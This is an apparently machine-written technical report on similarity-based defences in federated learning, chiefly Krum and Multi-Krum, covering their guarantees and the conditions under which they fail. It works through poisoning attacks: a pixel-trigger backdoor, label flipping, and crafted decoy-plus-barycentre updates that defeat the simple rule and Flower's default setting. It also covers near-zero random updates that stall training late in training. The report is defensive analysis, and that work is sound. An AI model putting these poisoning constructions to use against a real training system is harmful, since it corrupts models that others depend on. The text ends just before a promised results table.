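# Filtering federated learning clients by the similarity of their updates: when it stops malicious clients and when they defeat it

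## Why honest updates are expected to lie close together

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server holds the model, and each client trains it on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called an update. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for material such as photos and typed text. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at WeBank among the applications of federated learning.

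The server never sees the data behind an update, so it can't directly check that a client trained honestly. It can instead use a similarity filter, a rule that keeps, drops or reweights updates according to how close they are to one another. This is based on the idea that honest clients will send similar updates because they are all improving the same model. In the simplest case, we can calculate how similar those updates should be.

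### One round of training

In each training round, the server picks n clients and sends them the current model, a vector of d numbers. In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, each client uses its own data to compute a gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The server averages these gradients and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction. In FedAvg, each client takes many such steps by itself, then sends the total change. This reduces communication, which is the main constraint when the clients are phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with FedAvg.

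The usual average gives more weight to clients with more data. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that clients report these amounts themselves and the server cannot verify them, so a client can gain weight by lying. Giving each client an equal weight of 1/n removes that problem but leaves a worse one.

### How one client can steer the average

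A Byzantine client is one that may send any vector at all, through fault or malice. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single one defeats every weighted average. Suppose the server computes λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ from the updates V₁ to Vₙ, with no weight equal to zero, and the attacker controls client n and wants the result to be some vector U. The attacker sends

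Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the sum comes out as exactly U. Under equal weights this is n·U minus the sum of everyone else's updates. The server could protect itself by setting λₙ to zero, but then it has to know which client is the bad one.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows all the other updates. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, assumes a weaker attacker who sees only how the global model changes from round to round. This attacker cannot make the average exactly U, but hardly needs to, because among ten equally weighted clients, a malicious vector of length 1,000 adds a vector of length 100 to the average, whatever the others send.

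### What attackers want, and two meanings of "targeted"

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack is meant to cause a chosen error while other behaviour stays normal. For example, in an experiment by Fung and colleagues, the malicious clients all trained on handwritten 1s labelled as 7s. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which a pattern in the input triggers the error. To create one, the same researchers put one white pixel in the corner of each malicious client's images and labelled them all 7.

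These categories overlap. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) observes that an attack that ruins the model for everyone except a small group of clients resembles a targeted one. Terminology also varies between papers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies untargeted attacks under "availability", and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses "Byzantine" only for untargeted attacks, which is narrower than the definition above.

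The term "targeted" is more confusing because some papers also use it for attacks aimed at the defence. *XFED* (2026) separates "aggregation-targeted" attacks, which exploit knowledge of the server's rule, from "aggregation-agnostic" ones. "Crafted" is a safer word for updates used in attacks aimed at the defence. A crafted update is one the attacker computes from knowledge of the honest updates or of the filter, whatever the attack's goal.

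An attack can be targeted or crafted without being both. When clients run ordinary training on mislabelled 1s, the attack is targeted but not crafted. An attack that Khan and colleagues call Dyn-Opt is crafted but untargeted. The attacker starts from the mean of the honest updates and moves as far in a harmful direction as the server's rule allows.

Khan and colleagues consider targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect fewer inputs. That is a fair ranking of the damage, but I would not apply it to how hard the attacks are to detect.

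A backdoor needs only a small change to the model, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* reports that backdoored updates look and largely behave like clean ones.

### How far apart honest updates lie

Distance-based defences assume that honest updates resemble each other and that malicious ones are outliers. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes these assumptions as common to many robust methods, and Shi and colleagues add that the malicious updates should also be scattered. These filters evaluate each update as a whole. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) calls this vector-wise filtering, as opposed to rules such as the median that work on one coordinate at a time.

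The first assumption follows from a simple noise model, which Blanchard and colleagues use. Let every honest client draw its examples independently from the same distribution. An honest update is then

Vᵢ = g + εᵢ

where g is the true gradient, the one an unlimited supply of data would give, and εᵢ is noise from the particular examples that client i happened to draw. The noise averages to zero, is independent from client to client, and has standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. Its expected squared length is therefore dσ². The typical distance of an honest update from g is √d·σ, the honest spread.

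For two honest clients i and j, the gradient g cancels in the difference, which leaves εᵢ − εⱼ. Expanding the square gives

E‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² = E‖εᵢ‖² + E‖εⱼ‖² − 2E⟨εᵢ, εⱼ⟩ = 2dσ²

because the last term vanishes for independent noise with mean zero.

The running example in this report has n = 10 clients, of which f = 3 are malicious, a model with d = 10,000 parameters, and σ = 0.01. The honest spread is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the expected squared distance between two honest updates is 2. Real models are bigger. The smaller of the two digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained had 199,210 parameters, and the same σ would give it an honest spread of about 4.5. The spread grows with √d even when the noise in each parameter stays the same.

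If the noise is Gaussian and independent across coordinates, every honest update in the example lies at a distance of about 1 from g, each in its own direction, and none lies near g. "Close together" is therefore a slightly misleading description. The squared distance between two honest updates has a standard deviation of only 2σ²√(2d), or 0.028 in the example, so it is between 1.9 and 2.1 for nearly every honest pair. Coordinates of real gradients are correlated, so real distances vary more. A vector placed exactly at g would have a squared distance of about 1 to each honest update, half the squared distance between two honest updates.

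Clients can bring their updates closer together by using more data per gradient. Blanchard and colleagues note that averaging over a batch of b examples divides σ by √b, so the squared distance falls to 2dσ²/b. In the example, quadrupling the batch size halves the honest spread to 0.5 and reduces the squared distance from 2 to 0.5. Larger batches require more computation, and a phone can only use the examples it has.

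In FedAvg, each client's update is the total of many local steps, which is not an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The distance formula still holds if g is the mean honest update, because it depends only on honest updates having a common mean and independent noise.

### When clients hold different data

The assumption that honest updates share a common mean is the one most likely to fail. Data are IID when all clients draw from one distribution and non-IID when they do not. McMahan and colleagues designed federated learning with non-IID data in mind, since the data on a phone reflect one person's habits. Which clients take part in a round can also depend on their data, because speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different hours. Fung and colleagues use an extreme case of non-IID data in which each of ten clients holds images of a single digit.

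Each client now has its own mean gᵢ, and the expected squared distance becomes

E‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² = 2dσ² + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖².

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measure the differences between clients by ζ², a bound on the mean squared distance of the gᵢ from their overall average. If ζ² equals that mean, the expected squared distance between the updates of two honest clients picked independently at random is 2dσ² + 2ζ². Larger batches shrink only the first term. With ζ = 1 in the running example, the expected squared distance is 4, and batches a hundred times larger only reduce it to 2.02.

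There may also be no typical client. If half the clients hold +1 and half hold −1, the true mean is 0, but any rule that picks one client's value returns +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same problem when training with 20 clients and no attackers. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, altered so that each digit was rarer than the one before. On non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy. Krum, a filter that keeps the single update nearest to its neighbours, fell from 97.95% on IID data to 89.90% on non-IID data, which they equate with learning only the two or three most common digits.

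### Two measures of closeness

*ProDiGy* names Euclidean distance and cosine similarity as the two most popular measures. The Euclidean distance between two updates u and v, ‖u − v‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Their cosine similarity, ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖‖v‖), depends on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

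Cosine similarity ignores length, so an update and the same update multiplied by 1,000 have similarity 1. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) describes this problem in a filter that compares the direction of each client's update with one the server computes from its own data. Very large updates just inside the permitted angle can still disrupt training. The paper recommends a loose angle threshold and a second robust step after the filter.

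Euclidean distance does not reflect how a difference is spread across parameters. A change of 1 in one parameter gives the same distance as a change of 0.01 in each of 10,000 parameters. In the running example, a change of 0.01 is ordinary noise, while a change of 1 is 100 standard deviations. Euclidean distance also does not reflect whether a difference reverses the direction of learning. If g has length 0.1, the reversed vector −g is only 0.2 away from it, well within an honest spread of 1, although their cosine similarity is −1.

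Honest updates do not always agree in direction either. Under the noise model, the cosine similarity of two honest updates is roughly ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + dσ²). In the running example, this is 0.9 when g has length 3, 0.5 when it has length 1, and 0.01 when it has length 0.1. The gradient shrinks as training converges, so if the noise stays the same, honest updates end up nearly at right angles to one another, while the Euclidean distances between them do not change.

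### A view of the updates, and an honest majority

The server has to see clients' updates to compare them, but this can expose private data. McMahan and colleagues note that, for a simple model of word counts, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words a person typed. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. In the basic protocol of *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), pairs of clients share random masks that cancel when the server adds the updates. Each masked update looks like random numbers, and the server learns only what the sum reveals, so a similarity filter cannot compare the updates.

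Some protocols recover only the information a filter needs. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) uses two servers and reveals only the distances between updates. In Shahul and Harshan's *FORTA* (2025), clients exchange coded shares, from which the server decodes the difference between each pair of updates. In the running example, the server would decode 450,000 codewords a round, one for each of the 10,000 coordinates in each of the 45 pairs. Shahul and Harshan found that attackers can disguise small perturbations as rounding error in the decoding. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes such protocols as often resource-intensive or dependent on relaxed trust assumptions.

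The other usual premise is that most clients are honest; *H+* (2025) gives a malicious share below one half as the typical requirement. If half the clients are malicious, they can pick a false gradient and scatter their updates around it with the same spread as the honest ones. The server then receives two groups of the same size and spread, and it cannot tell which to keep by comparing the updates. The proof for Krum requires slightly more, 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of malicious clients and n is the total. With ten clients, this condition holds for three malicious clients but not for four.

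This condition has to hold in every round, which is harder than meeting it on average. If 30% of a large population of clients is malicious and the server draws ten at random each round, four or more of the ten will be malicious in about 35% of rounds.

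## Krum: choosing the update nearest to its neighbours

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which adds up each update's squared distances to the others, leaving out the largest distances, and keeps the update with the smallest total. They showed that if the totals include every distance, the rule tolerates one malicious client but not two.

### How two colluders defeat the simple rule

Let V̄ be the mean of all n updates, malicious ones included. For any vector U,

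Σᵢ‖U − Vᵢ‖² = n‖U − V̄‖² + Σᵢ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖².

The last term is the same for every U, so the simple rule picks the update nearest to the mean, or barycentre. One attacker can drag the mean far away by sending a huge vector. The rule will not choose that vector, because it lies even further out than the mean, but a second attacker can send the displaced mean itself. The rule selects this update because no other can have a smaller total.

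In a simple example, seven clients train a model with a single parameter, and two of them are malicious. The honest clients send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which have a mean of 1.0. One attacker sends −65 as a decoy, and the other sends −10, the mean of all seven numbers.

| Update | Sender | Total over all six others | Krum score (three nearest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | honest | 4,402.2 | 0.90 |
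| 0.9 | honest | 4,462.1 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | honest | 4,477.5 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | honest | 4,508.5 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | honest | 4,540.2 | 0.45 |
| −10 | malicious | 3,630.5 | 350.1 |
| −65 | malicious | 24,805.5 | 11,658.1 |

The simple rule picks −10 because the decoy adds more than 4,000 to every honest total but only 3,025 to its partner's. That update would move the model in the wrong direction and ten times too far.

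### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates. For each update Vᵢ, the server

1. computes the squared distance from Vᵢ to each of the other n − 1 updates;
2. adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these, which gives the Krum score of Vᵢ.

The server then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. In the example, each score covers 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours. The three nearest to 1.2 are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9, so its score is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.17, the lowest of the seven. The decoy no longer affects any honest score. The attacker at −10 has only one partner, so at least two of its three neighbours must be honest, and every honest update is more than ten units away from it.

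Blanchard and colleagues also considered a majority rule, which compares every group of n − f updates and keeps the one with the smallest diameter. It is more robust than the simple rule, but the number of groups grows exponentially. There are 120 groups for ten clients with three malicious, and about 4.5 million for 25 clients with eleven malicious. Krum's running time grows as n²(d + log n), and with ten clients it needs only 45 distances.

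Krum always outputs a copy of one client's update. *SWB-DM* (2026) contrasts this with rules that blend several clients' updates and so dilute a bad one. Copying a single update is also noisier than averaging several. In the running example, an honest update typically lies at a distance of 1 from g, while the average of seven randomly chosen honest updates would lie at about 1/√7 ≈ 0.38.

Multi-Krum averages m updates rather than selecting one. The 2017 version runs Krum, removes the selected update and repeats until it has m updates, which requires n − m > 2f + 2. With n = 10 and f = 3, this allows only m = 1. The version now commonly used computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the seven-client example with m = 3, it averages 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 to get 1.03, which is closer to the honest mean than Krum's 1.2. Blanchard and colleagues left the robustness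 of this one-pass version as an open problem.

### What Krum guarantees

Krum can select a malicious update. If the second attacker in the example sends 1.05 instead of −10, its update scores 0.0475, lower than the best honest score of 0.0525, so Krum selects it. This does no harm because 1.05 is close to the honest mean. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit the effect of the selected update, whoever sent it.

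The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues chose is (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, where α is an angle of at least 0 and less than 90°. Suppose the honest updates are independent draws of a random vector G with mean g. The f Byzantine vectors can be anything, and may depend on the honest ones. A rule with output F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if

(i) ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0, and

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the form E‖G‖^r₁ · … · E‖G‖^rₙ₋₁, with r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ = r.

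Under condition (i), the average output points within 90 degrees of the true gradient, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the error on average. Condition (ii) limits the output's size relative to the size of honest updates. Without this limit, rare but enormous steps could ruin training even if the average direction were right.

Proposition 1 of their paper gives circumstances in which Krum meets this definition. With √d·σ as the honest spread, if 2f + 2 < n and

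η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖, where

η(n, f) = √( 2·( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ) ),

then Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient with sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ / ‖g‖.

The proof shows that Krum's expected output lies within η·√d·σ of g, where √d·σ is the spread of the honest updates. If this distance is less than the length of g, every vector that close to g has a positive inner product with it, which gives condition (i).

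### How the proof handles a malicious winner

Every update has n − f − 2 neighbours, of which at most f are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. The requirement 2f + 2 < n guarantees at least one honest neighbour. The proof compares the winning update with the average of its honest neighbours.

The comparison is easy if Krum selects an honest update. The expected squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ², so the average squared distance from an honest update to its nearest honest neighbours has an expected value of at most 2dσ².

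Now suppose Krum selects a Byzantine vector Bₖ. We can't assume anything about its distribution, because the attacker chose it. But Krum selects the vector with the lowest score, so the score of Bₖ is no higher than that of any honest update Vᵢ. That score includes the squared distances from Bₖ to its honest neighbours, so their sum is also no higher than the score of Vᵢ.

That score may include distances to Byzantine neighbours, which the attacker also controls. The number of neighbours allows the proof to bound these distances. Of the n − 1 other updates, n − f − 2 are neighbours of Vᵢ, which leaves f + 1 non-neighbours. Only f clients are Byzantine, so at least one non-neighbour is honest, and it lies at least as far from Vᵢ as any neighbour does. The proof can therefore replace every Byzantine distance in the score with the distance to this honest update. Only distances between honest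 updates remain, and the noise model limits those.

Dividing by the smallest possible number of honest neighbours gives a bound for one Byzantine winner of

2dσ²·[(n − f − 2) + f(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2).

The proof sums this over the f possible Byzantine winners and adds 2dσ² for each of the n − f possible honest winners, which gives η²·dσ². In the running example, where dσ² = 1, the honest cases contribute 14 and the Byzantine cases 69, so η² = 83 and η ≈ 9.1.

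The sum treats every client as if Krum selected it in every round, so the resulting bound is far from tight. With ten clients and no attackers, the formula gives an η of 4.5, although Krum's expected output would be exactly g if the noise were symmetric.

The first step of the proof also has a gap. It treats the average of the winner's honest neighbours as a vector with mean g. Each honest update has mean g, but those nearest to the winner may not, because the attacker influences which updates are nearest. We can fix this by adding √((n − f)/(n − 2f − 2)) to η. In the running example, this raises η from 9.1 to 11.0, so the result still holds under a slightly stricter condition.

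### What the condition demands

To meet the condition, the honest spread must be less than 1/η of the gradient's length, or 11% when n = 10 and f = 3. The running example has a spread of 1, so the gradient must be longer than 9.1.

The spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so clients whose spread starts equal to the gradient's length need batches more than η² times larger to meet the condition.

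| n | f | η | Largest honest spread, as a share of ‖g‖ | Batch increase needed if the spread equals ‖g‖ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 4.8 | 21% | 23 times |
| 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 17% | 36 times |
| 10 | 3 | 9.1 | 11% | 83 times |
| 18 | 5 | 12.0 | 8.3% | 144 times |
| 25 | 11 | 58.6 | 1.7% | 3,438 times |

With 25 clients, 11 of them attackers, a client that used batches of 32 examples would need batches of about 110,000, more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The batch must be this large because n − 2f − 2, which divides the largest term, is only 1. Adding one honest client raises it to 2, and the batch then needs to be 1,867 times its original size.

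Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee fast training either. In the running example with a gradient of length 10, sin α is 0.91, so the theorem guarantees only 9% of the progress along g that the true gradient would give.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, checked whether real gradients meet the condition. They measured the ratio of honest gradients' noise to their length over the first 100 training steps, for several batch sizes. For 18 clients, five of them malicious, they put Multi-Krum's limit on this ratio at 0.08, which agrees with the table. Real gradients exceeded the limit even with the largest batch they tried, 256 examples. They concluded that Multi-Krum, though widely used, does not seem to give any practical guarantee.

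### A tighter bound

Some of this strictness comes from the 2017 proof rather than from Krum. Blanchard and colleagues asked whether η could be smaller. Later work moved to definitions that do not depend on how honest gradients are distributed, such as the one in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022).

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use a definition of this kind. They take the squared distance from a rule's output to the average of the honest updates, and divide it by the mean squared distance of the honest updates from that average. The robustness coefficient κ* is the largest value this ratio can reach, whatever the honest and malicious clients send. For Krum they prove

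κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)²·(n − f)/(n − 2f),

which is 10.2 for n = 10 and f = 3. Their version of Krum counts n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than the original, and needs only n > 2f.

This bound also limits the direction of Krum's output. The average of all the honest updates involves no selection, so its mean is g and the gap in the older proof does not arise. Under the noise model, the expected output of this version of Krum lies within 2.96 honest spreads of g for n = 10 and f = 3, and within 5.03 for n = 25 and f = 11. The spread can therefore be up to 34% of the gradient's length in the smaller case and 20% in the larger one before the bound stops limiting the direction. If the spread starts out equal to the gradient's length, clients need batches 9 and 25 times larger to reach these limits, instead of the 83 and 3,438 times required by the older proof.

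This is a big improvement, but the gradients measured in 2019 would probably still have been too noisy for Multi-Krum. El Mhamdi and colleagues also tested minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the most compact group of n − f updates. With five malicious clients, real gradients were too noisy for that rule as well, even though its limit allows more noise than the new one for Krum.

Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof that one-pass Multi-Krum is robust, which settles the 2017 question under the newer definition. When Multi-Krum averages n − f = 7 of ten updates, its coefficient is between 3 and 7.8, compared with between 1.3 and 10.2 for Krum. These ranges overlap, so either rule could have the better worst case here. The paper cites several experimental comparisons in which Multi-Krum did better.

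### Why the guarantee lapses late in training

As training converges, the gradient g shrinks but the noise may not, because the gradients of individual examples can still point in different directions when their average is close to zero. The batch size needed to meet the condition grows with the inverse square of g's length, so halving that length quadruples the batch size.

In the running example, a gradient of length 10 satisfies the 2017 condition without larger batches. Clients need batches 3.3 times larger at length 5, 83 times larger at length 1, and 8,300 times larger at length 0.1. The newer bound divides these numbers by about 9.5, but they still grow as the gradient shrinks. El Mhamdi and colleagues took their measurements at the start of training, when gradients are usually longest, so the condition was probably even further from being met later on.

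Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the gradient goes to zero, but the proof assumes that the condition holds at every point, so the noise must vanish wherever the gradient does. They therefore suggest reading the theorem as a guarantee that the model reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most η·√d·σ and the error surface is "almost flat". Inside that region, attackers can exploit the noise to bias Krum's selection, for example when several of them send the same reversed gradient.

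What counts as "almost flat" depends on the noise. In the running example, the region includes every point where the gradient is shorter than 9.1, more than nine times the honest spread, so a model could enter it long before it is accurate.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, study training in which each honest client protects privacy by adding random noise of a fixed size to its gradient. They prove that this noise, which never vanishes, prevents any aggregation rule from satisfying a condition of this type everywhere. They instead use a condition that applies only while the gradient is longer than a chosen threshold, and prove that training then reaches a point where the gradient is about as short as that threshold.

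Training can still succeed when the condition is not met. Guerraoui and colleagues ran 2,160 experiments with 15 clients, of which three or six were malicious, and found reasonable accuracy in some settings that violated even the relaxed condition. They suggest that this may be because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, or because the attacks that researchers test are weaker than the worst possible ones. If the second explanation is right, a stronger attack could still make training fail in those settings.

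In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the late problem "Late-stage Failure". They tested Multi-Krum with 20% of clients maliciously relabelling images, for example from cat to dog. The defence held for about 20 rounds and then collapsed, with an average attack success rate of 41.97% over the next 30 rounds. The paper takes this to mean that nearly half of the malicious updates evaded detection, but an attack success rate normally measures how many images are misclassified, not how many updates evade detection.

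Their explanation is that all updates shrink towards zero as the model converges, so the distances between honest and malicious updates shrink too. Shrinking alone doesn't change which update Krum chooses, though, because if every update becomes a hundred times smaller, every Krum score becomes 10,000 times smaller and the ranking stays the same. Their result depends instead on two other assumptions, that the attackers keep their updates about as small as the honest ones and that the honest updates have a mean of zero. When the mean is zero, the honest updates no longer share a common direction, and the condition in Proposition 1 fails however small the noise is.

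Late in training, Che and colleagues replace distance tests with a score that combines each client's gradient and training loss, because they expect poisoned examples to remain hard to fit. But clients report their own loss, so an attacker could understate it.

### Krum in current software

Federated learning software still offers Krum. In September 2026, Flower Labs listed it in the reference documentation for its open-source framework, Flower. Another library, documented in Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum*, includes a function that computes the largest honest deviation, relative to the gradient, that the condition allows, so users can compare this limit with their own measurements.

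Flower uses the original n − f − 2 neighbours and the one-pass form of Multi-Krum, according to Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025). Its Krum is the same code with m = 1. The user sets f, which defaults to zero. With that default and ten clients, each score covers eight of the nine other updates and leaves out only the furthest.

This default makes the barycentre attack possible again. Suppose seven honest clients send values close to 0, two attackers send 70 and a third sends 10. Each honest client's score is about 10² + 70² = 5,000, because the sum leaves out only one of the two 70s. The third attacker's score is about 7 × 10² + 60² = 4,300, so Krum selects that attacker's update. With f set to 3, the honest scores are close to zero and the attack fails.

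Setting f too low can let decoys back into the scores, but setting it too high weakens Krum's guarantee. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* bounds Krum's robustness coefficient by 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂), where f̂ is the server's estimate of f. With ten clients and three attackers, raising the estimate from 3 to 4 weakens the guarantee by increasing the bound from 10.5 to 14.

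Flower's code does not check that n > 2f + 2. If n − f − 2 falls below one, it continues with a single neighbour. This matters when the server samples few clients per round. *SWB-DM* points out that no value of f satisfies the requirement with two clients, and that one attacker requires at least five clients.

Flower's Multi-Krum weights each selected update by the number of training examples its client reports, so a malicious client that passes the filter can gain influence by exaggerating that number.

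## Random updates: the attack that similarity filters stop

The simplest attack requires no knowledge of the honest updates. Each attacker draws every coordinate of its update independently from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the attackers don't coordinate. Krum rejects such updates when they are large. Whether it also rejects small ones depends on how large the gradient is relative to the noise in the honest updates.

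### Why large random updates are far from everything

Let Aⱼ and Aₖ be the updates of two attackers. Both are pure noise with expected squared length ds², and they are independent, so

E‖Aⱼ − Aₖ‖² = 2ds².

An honest update is Vᵢ = g + εᵢ, so its difference from an attacker's update is g + εᵢ − Aₖ. The cross terms vanish as they did for two honest clients, which leaves

E‖Vᵢ − Aₖ‖² = ‖g‖² + dσ² + ds².

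Suppose the gradient in the running example has length 2 and the attackers use s = 0.1, ten times the honest noise. The expected squared distance is then 2 between two honest clients, 105 between an attacker and an honest client, and 200 between two attackers. The attackers are further from each other than from the honest clients.

Random updates from different attackers are rarely similar because independent random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles. With 10,000 parameters, the cosine similarity of two such vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.01. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between them is then close to the sum of their squared lengths. With one parameter, two attackers could easily send similar numbers by chance, but with 10,000 the chance is negligible.

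With ten clients and three attackers, Krum scores each client by summing the squared distances to its five nearest neighbours. An honest client has six honest peers, each at a squared distance of about 2, so it scores about 5 × 2 = 10. An attacker's five nearest neighbours are all honest, each at a squared distance of about 105, so it scores about 5 × 105 = 525. With Gaussian noise, the attacker's score has a standard deviation of only about 7, so an attacker will practically never score lower than an honest client.

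Adding more attackers of this kind doesn't make the attack more effective, because none of them lowers another's score. If seven of the ten clients sent this noise and the server set f to 7, each score would cover a single neighbour. An honest client would score about 2 and an attacker about 105. An honest majority is necessary only when attackers can form a rival group, and large independent noise never forms one.

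### When small random updates win

Attackers can reduce s until their updates almost vanish. At s = 0.001, ds² is 0.01, so all three attackers are near zero and the squared distance between any two is 0.02. Each attacker's score is the sum of its squared distances to the other two attackers and to three honest neighbours. With a gradient of length 2, those neighbours are at a squared distance of 5.01, so the attacker scores 2 × 0.02 + 3 × 5.01, or about 15. Krum still rejects it, because the honest clients score about 10.

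If the gradient has length 1, the squared distance to an honest client falls to 2.01. The attacker then scores about 6 and wins.

| Attackers' noise s | Attacker's score, ‖g‖ = 2 | Attacker's score, ‖g‖ = 1 | Honest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 525 | 510 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 15 | 6 | 10 |

With s = 0.001, attackers start to win when the gradient is shorter than about 1.5. At a gradient length of 1, they win with any s below about 0.0076. Attackers whose noise is larger than the honest noise lose at any gradient length, because their expected squared distance to every other client is above 2dσ².

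The filter rejects large random updates because they are far from every other update. It rejects small ones only if the gradient is large enough to separate the honest updates from zero, so randomness alone does not explain why the filter works.

### How much harm a near-zero update does

When Krum selects one of these small updates, the model moves about 0.1 times the step size in a random direction, so on average it makes no progress. The gradient stays about as long as before, and Krum can select an attacker's update again in the next round. The expected output has no component along g, which breaks the first condition of Byzantine resilience. This is consistent with Krum's 2017 guarantee, which in this example doesn't cover gradients shorter than 9.1.

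If the gradient g has length 1, a near-zero update and a typical honest update are both at a distance of about 1 from g. The honest clients' errors point in different directions and largely cancel over many rounds, but a near-zero update has the same error every time because it always leaves out the gradient.

Training would slow down under Multi-Krum but not stop. If Multi-Krum averaged the seven lowest-scoring updates, it would include all three from attackers and four from honest clients, so the average would keep about 57% of the gradient. Under Krum, larger batches can restart progress. Quadrupling the batch size at this gradient length lowers the honest score to 2.5 and the attacker's to about 3.8, so Krum selects an honest update again. Once the gradient's length falls below about 0.75, the attackers' updates again score lower than the honest ones.

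A network fault could have the same effect. In the system Blanchard and colleagues describe, the server treats a missing update as a vector of zeros. If the gradient had length 1 and three clients sent no update, those clients would each score about 6, so Krum would select a zero vector and the model would not change. A server can avoid this by leaving missing clients out of the comparison.

Such a stall matters less if the model is already accurate when it happens. Near-zero noise cannot push the model towards a chosen error or undo what it has learned.

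### The early noise experiments

Krum's first preprint had no experiments. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the version presented at the NIPS conference, added tests in which a third of the clients sent Gaussian noise. The tests used MNIST and Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails for training spam filters. According to the reviews NIPS published with the paper, Krum worked much better than averaging as the number of attackers grew.

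Without attackers, however, Krum performed much worse than averaging. One reviewer doubted that anyone would accept this worse performance unless they were sure that at least a third of the clients were malicious. Part of the gap is probably because Krum uses only one client's update, and each honest client computed its update from only three examples.

The paper also measured this loss of accuracy at different batch sizes, but only after 500 rounds. Another reviewer pointed out that 500 batches of 100 examples amount to 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. The results therefore cover early training, when the gradient is usually large and random updates are easiest to reject.

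Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, ran a similar test by training a network with two hidden layers on MNIST. Six of the 20 clients were malicious and sent Gaussian noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 200. Averaged over ten runs, the results showed that plain averaging failed and that the other rules differed very little. Multi-Krum learned slightly more slowly than the best of them. Krum was among the slowest, but this was also true without attackers, so the noise probably wasn't the cause. *Phocas* (2018) reports much the same result for the same attack.

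Noise this large is a very easy test for a similarity filter. In the running example, each malicious update would have length 20,000 and a Krum score of about two billion, compared with 10 for an honest client. Three such updates would add noise of length about 3,500 to the plain average, while the gradient would contribute only 1.4.

Xie and colleagues also tested Medoid, which picks the update with the smallest total distance to all the others. They note that Medoid is not Byzantine resilient, yet it performed about as well as Krum. Colluding attackers could defeat it with coordinated decoys, but random attackers don't send any.

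Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning*, distinguish attackers whose gradients are far from the median from those who pass as honest clients. They think Krum is good at rejecting the first kind but often fails to reject the second. A test that uses noise with a standard deviation of 200 covers only the first kind.

### Noise and sign flipping from half the clients

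In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) tested Krum with five malicious clients out of ten, two more than its proof allows. The clients held IID shares of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), all of which have ten classes. Training lasted 50 rounds, and the attacks started at round 15.

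In the noise attack, each malicious client added Gaussian noise with mean 0.25 and variance 1 to every coordinate of its genuine update. In sign flipping, it reversed the sign of its update. In label flipping, it trained on data with class 0 relabelled as 9, class 1 as 8, and so on. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent after the attacks began, over three runs.

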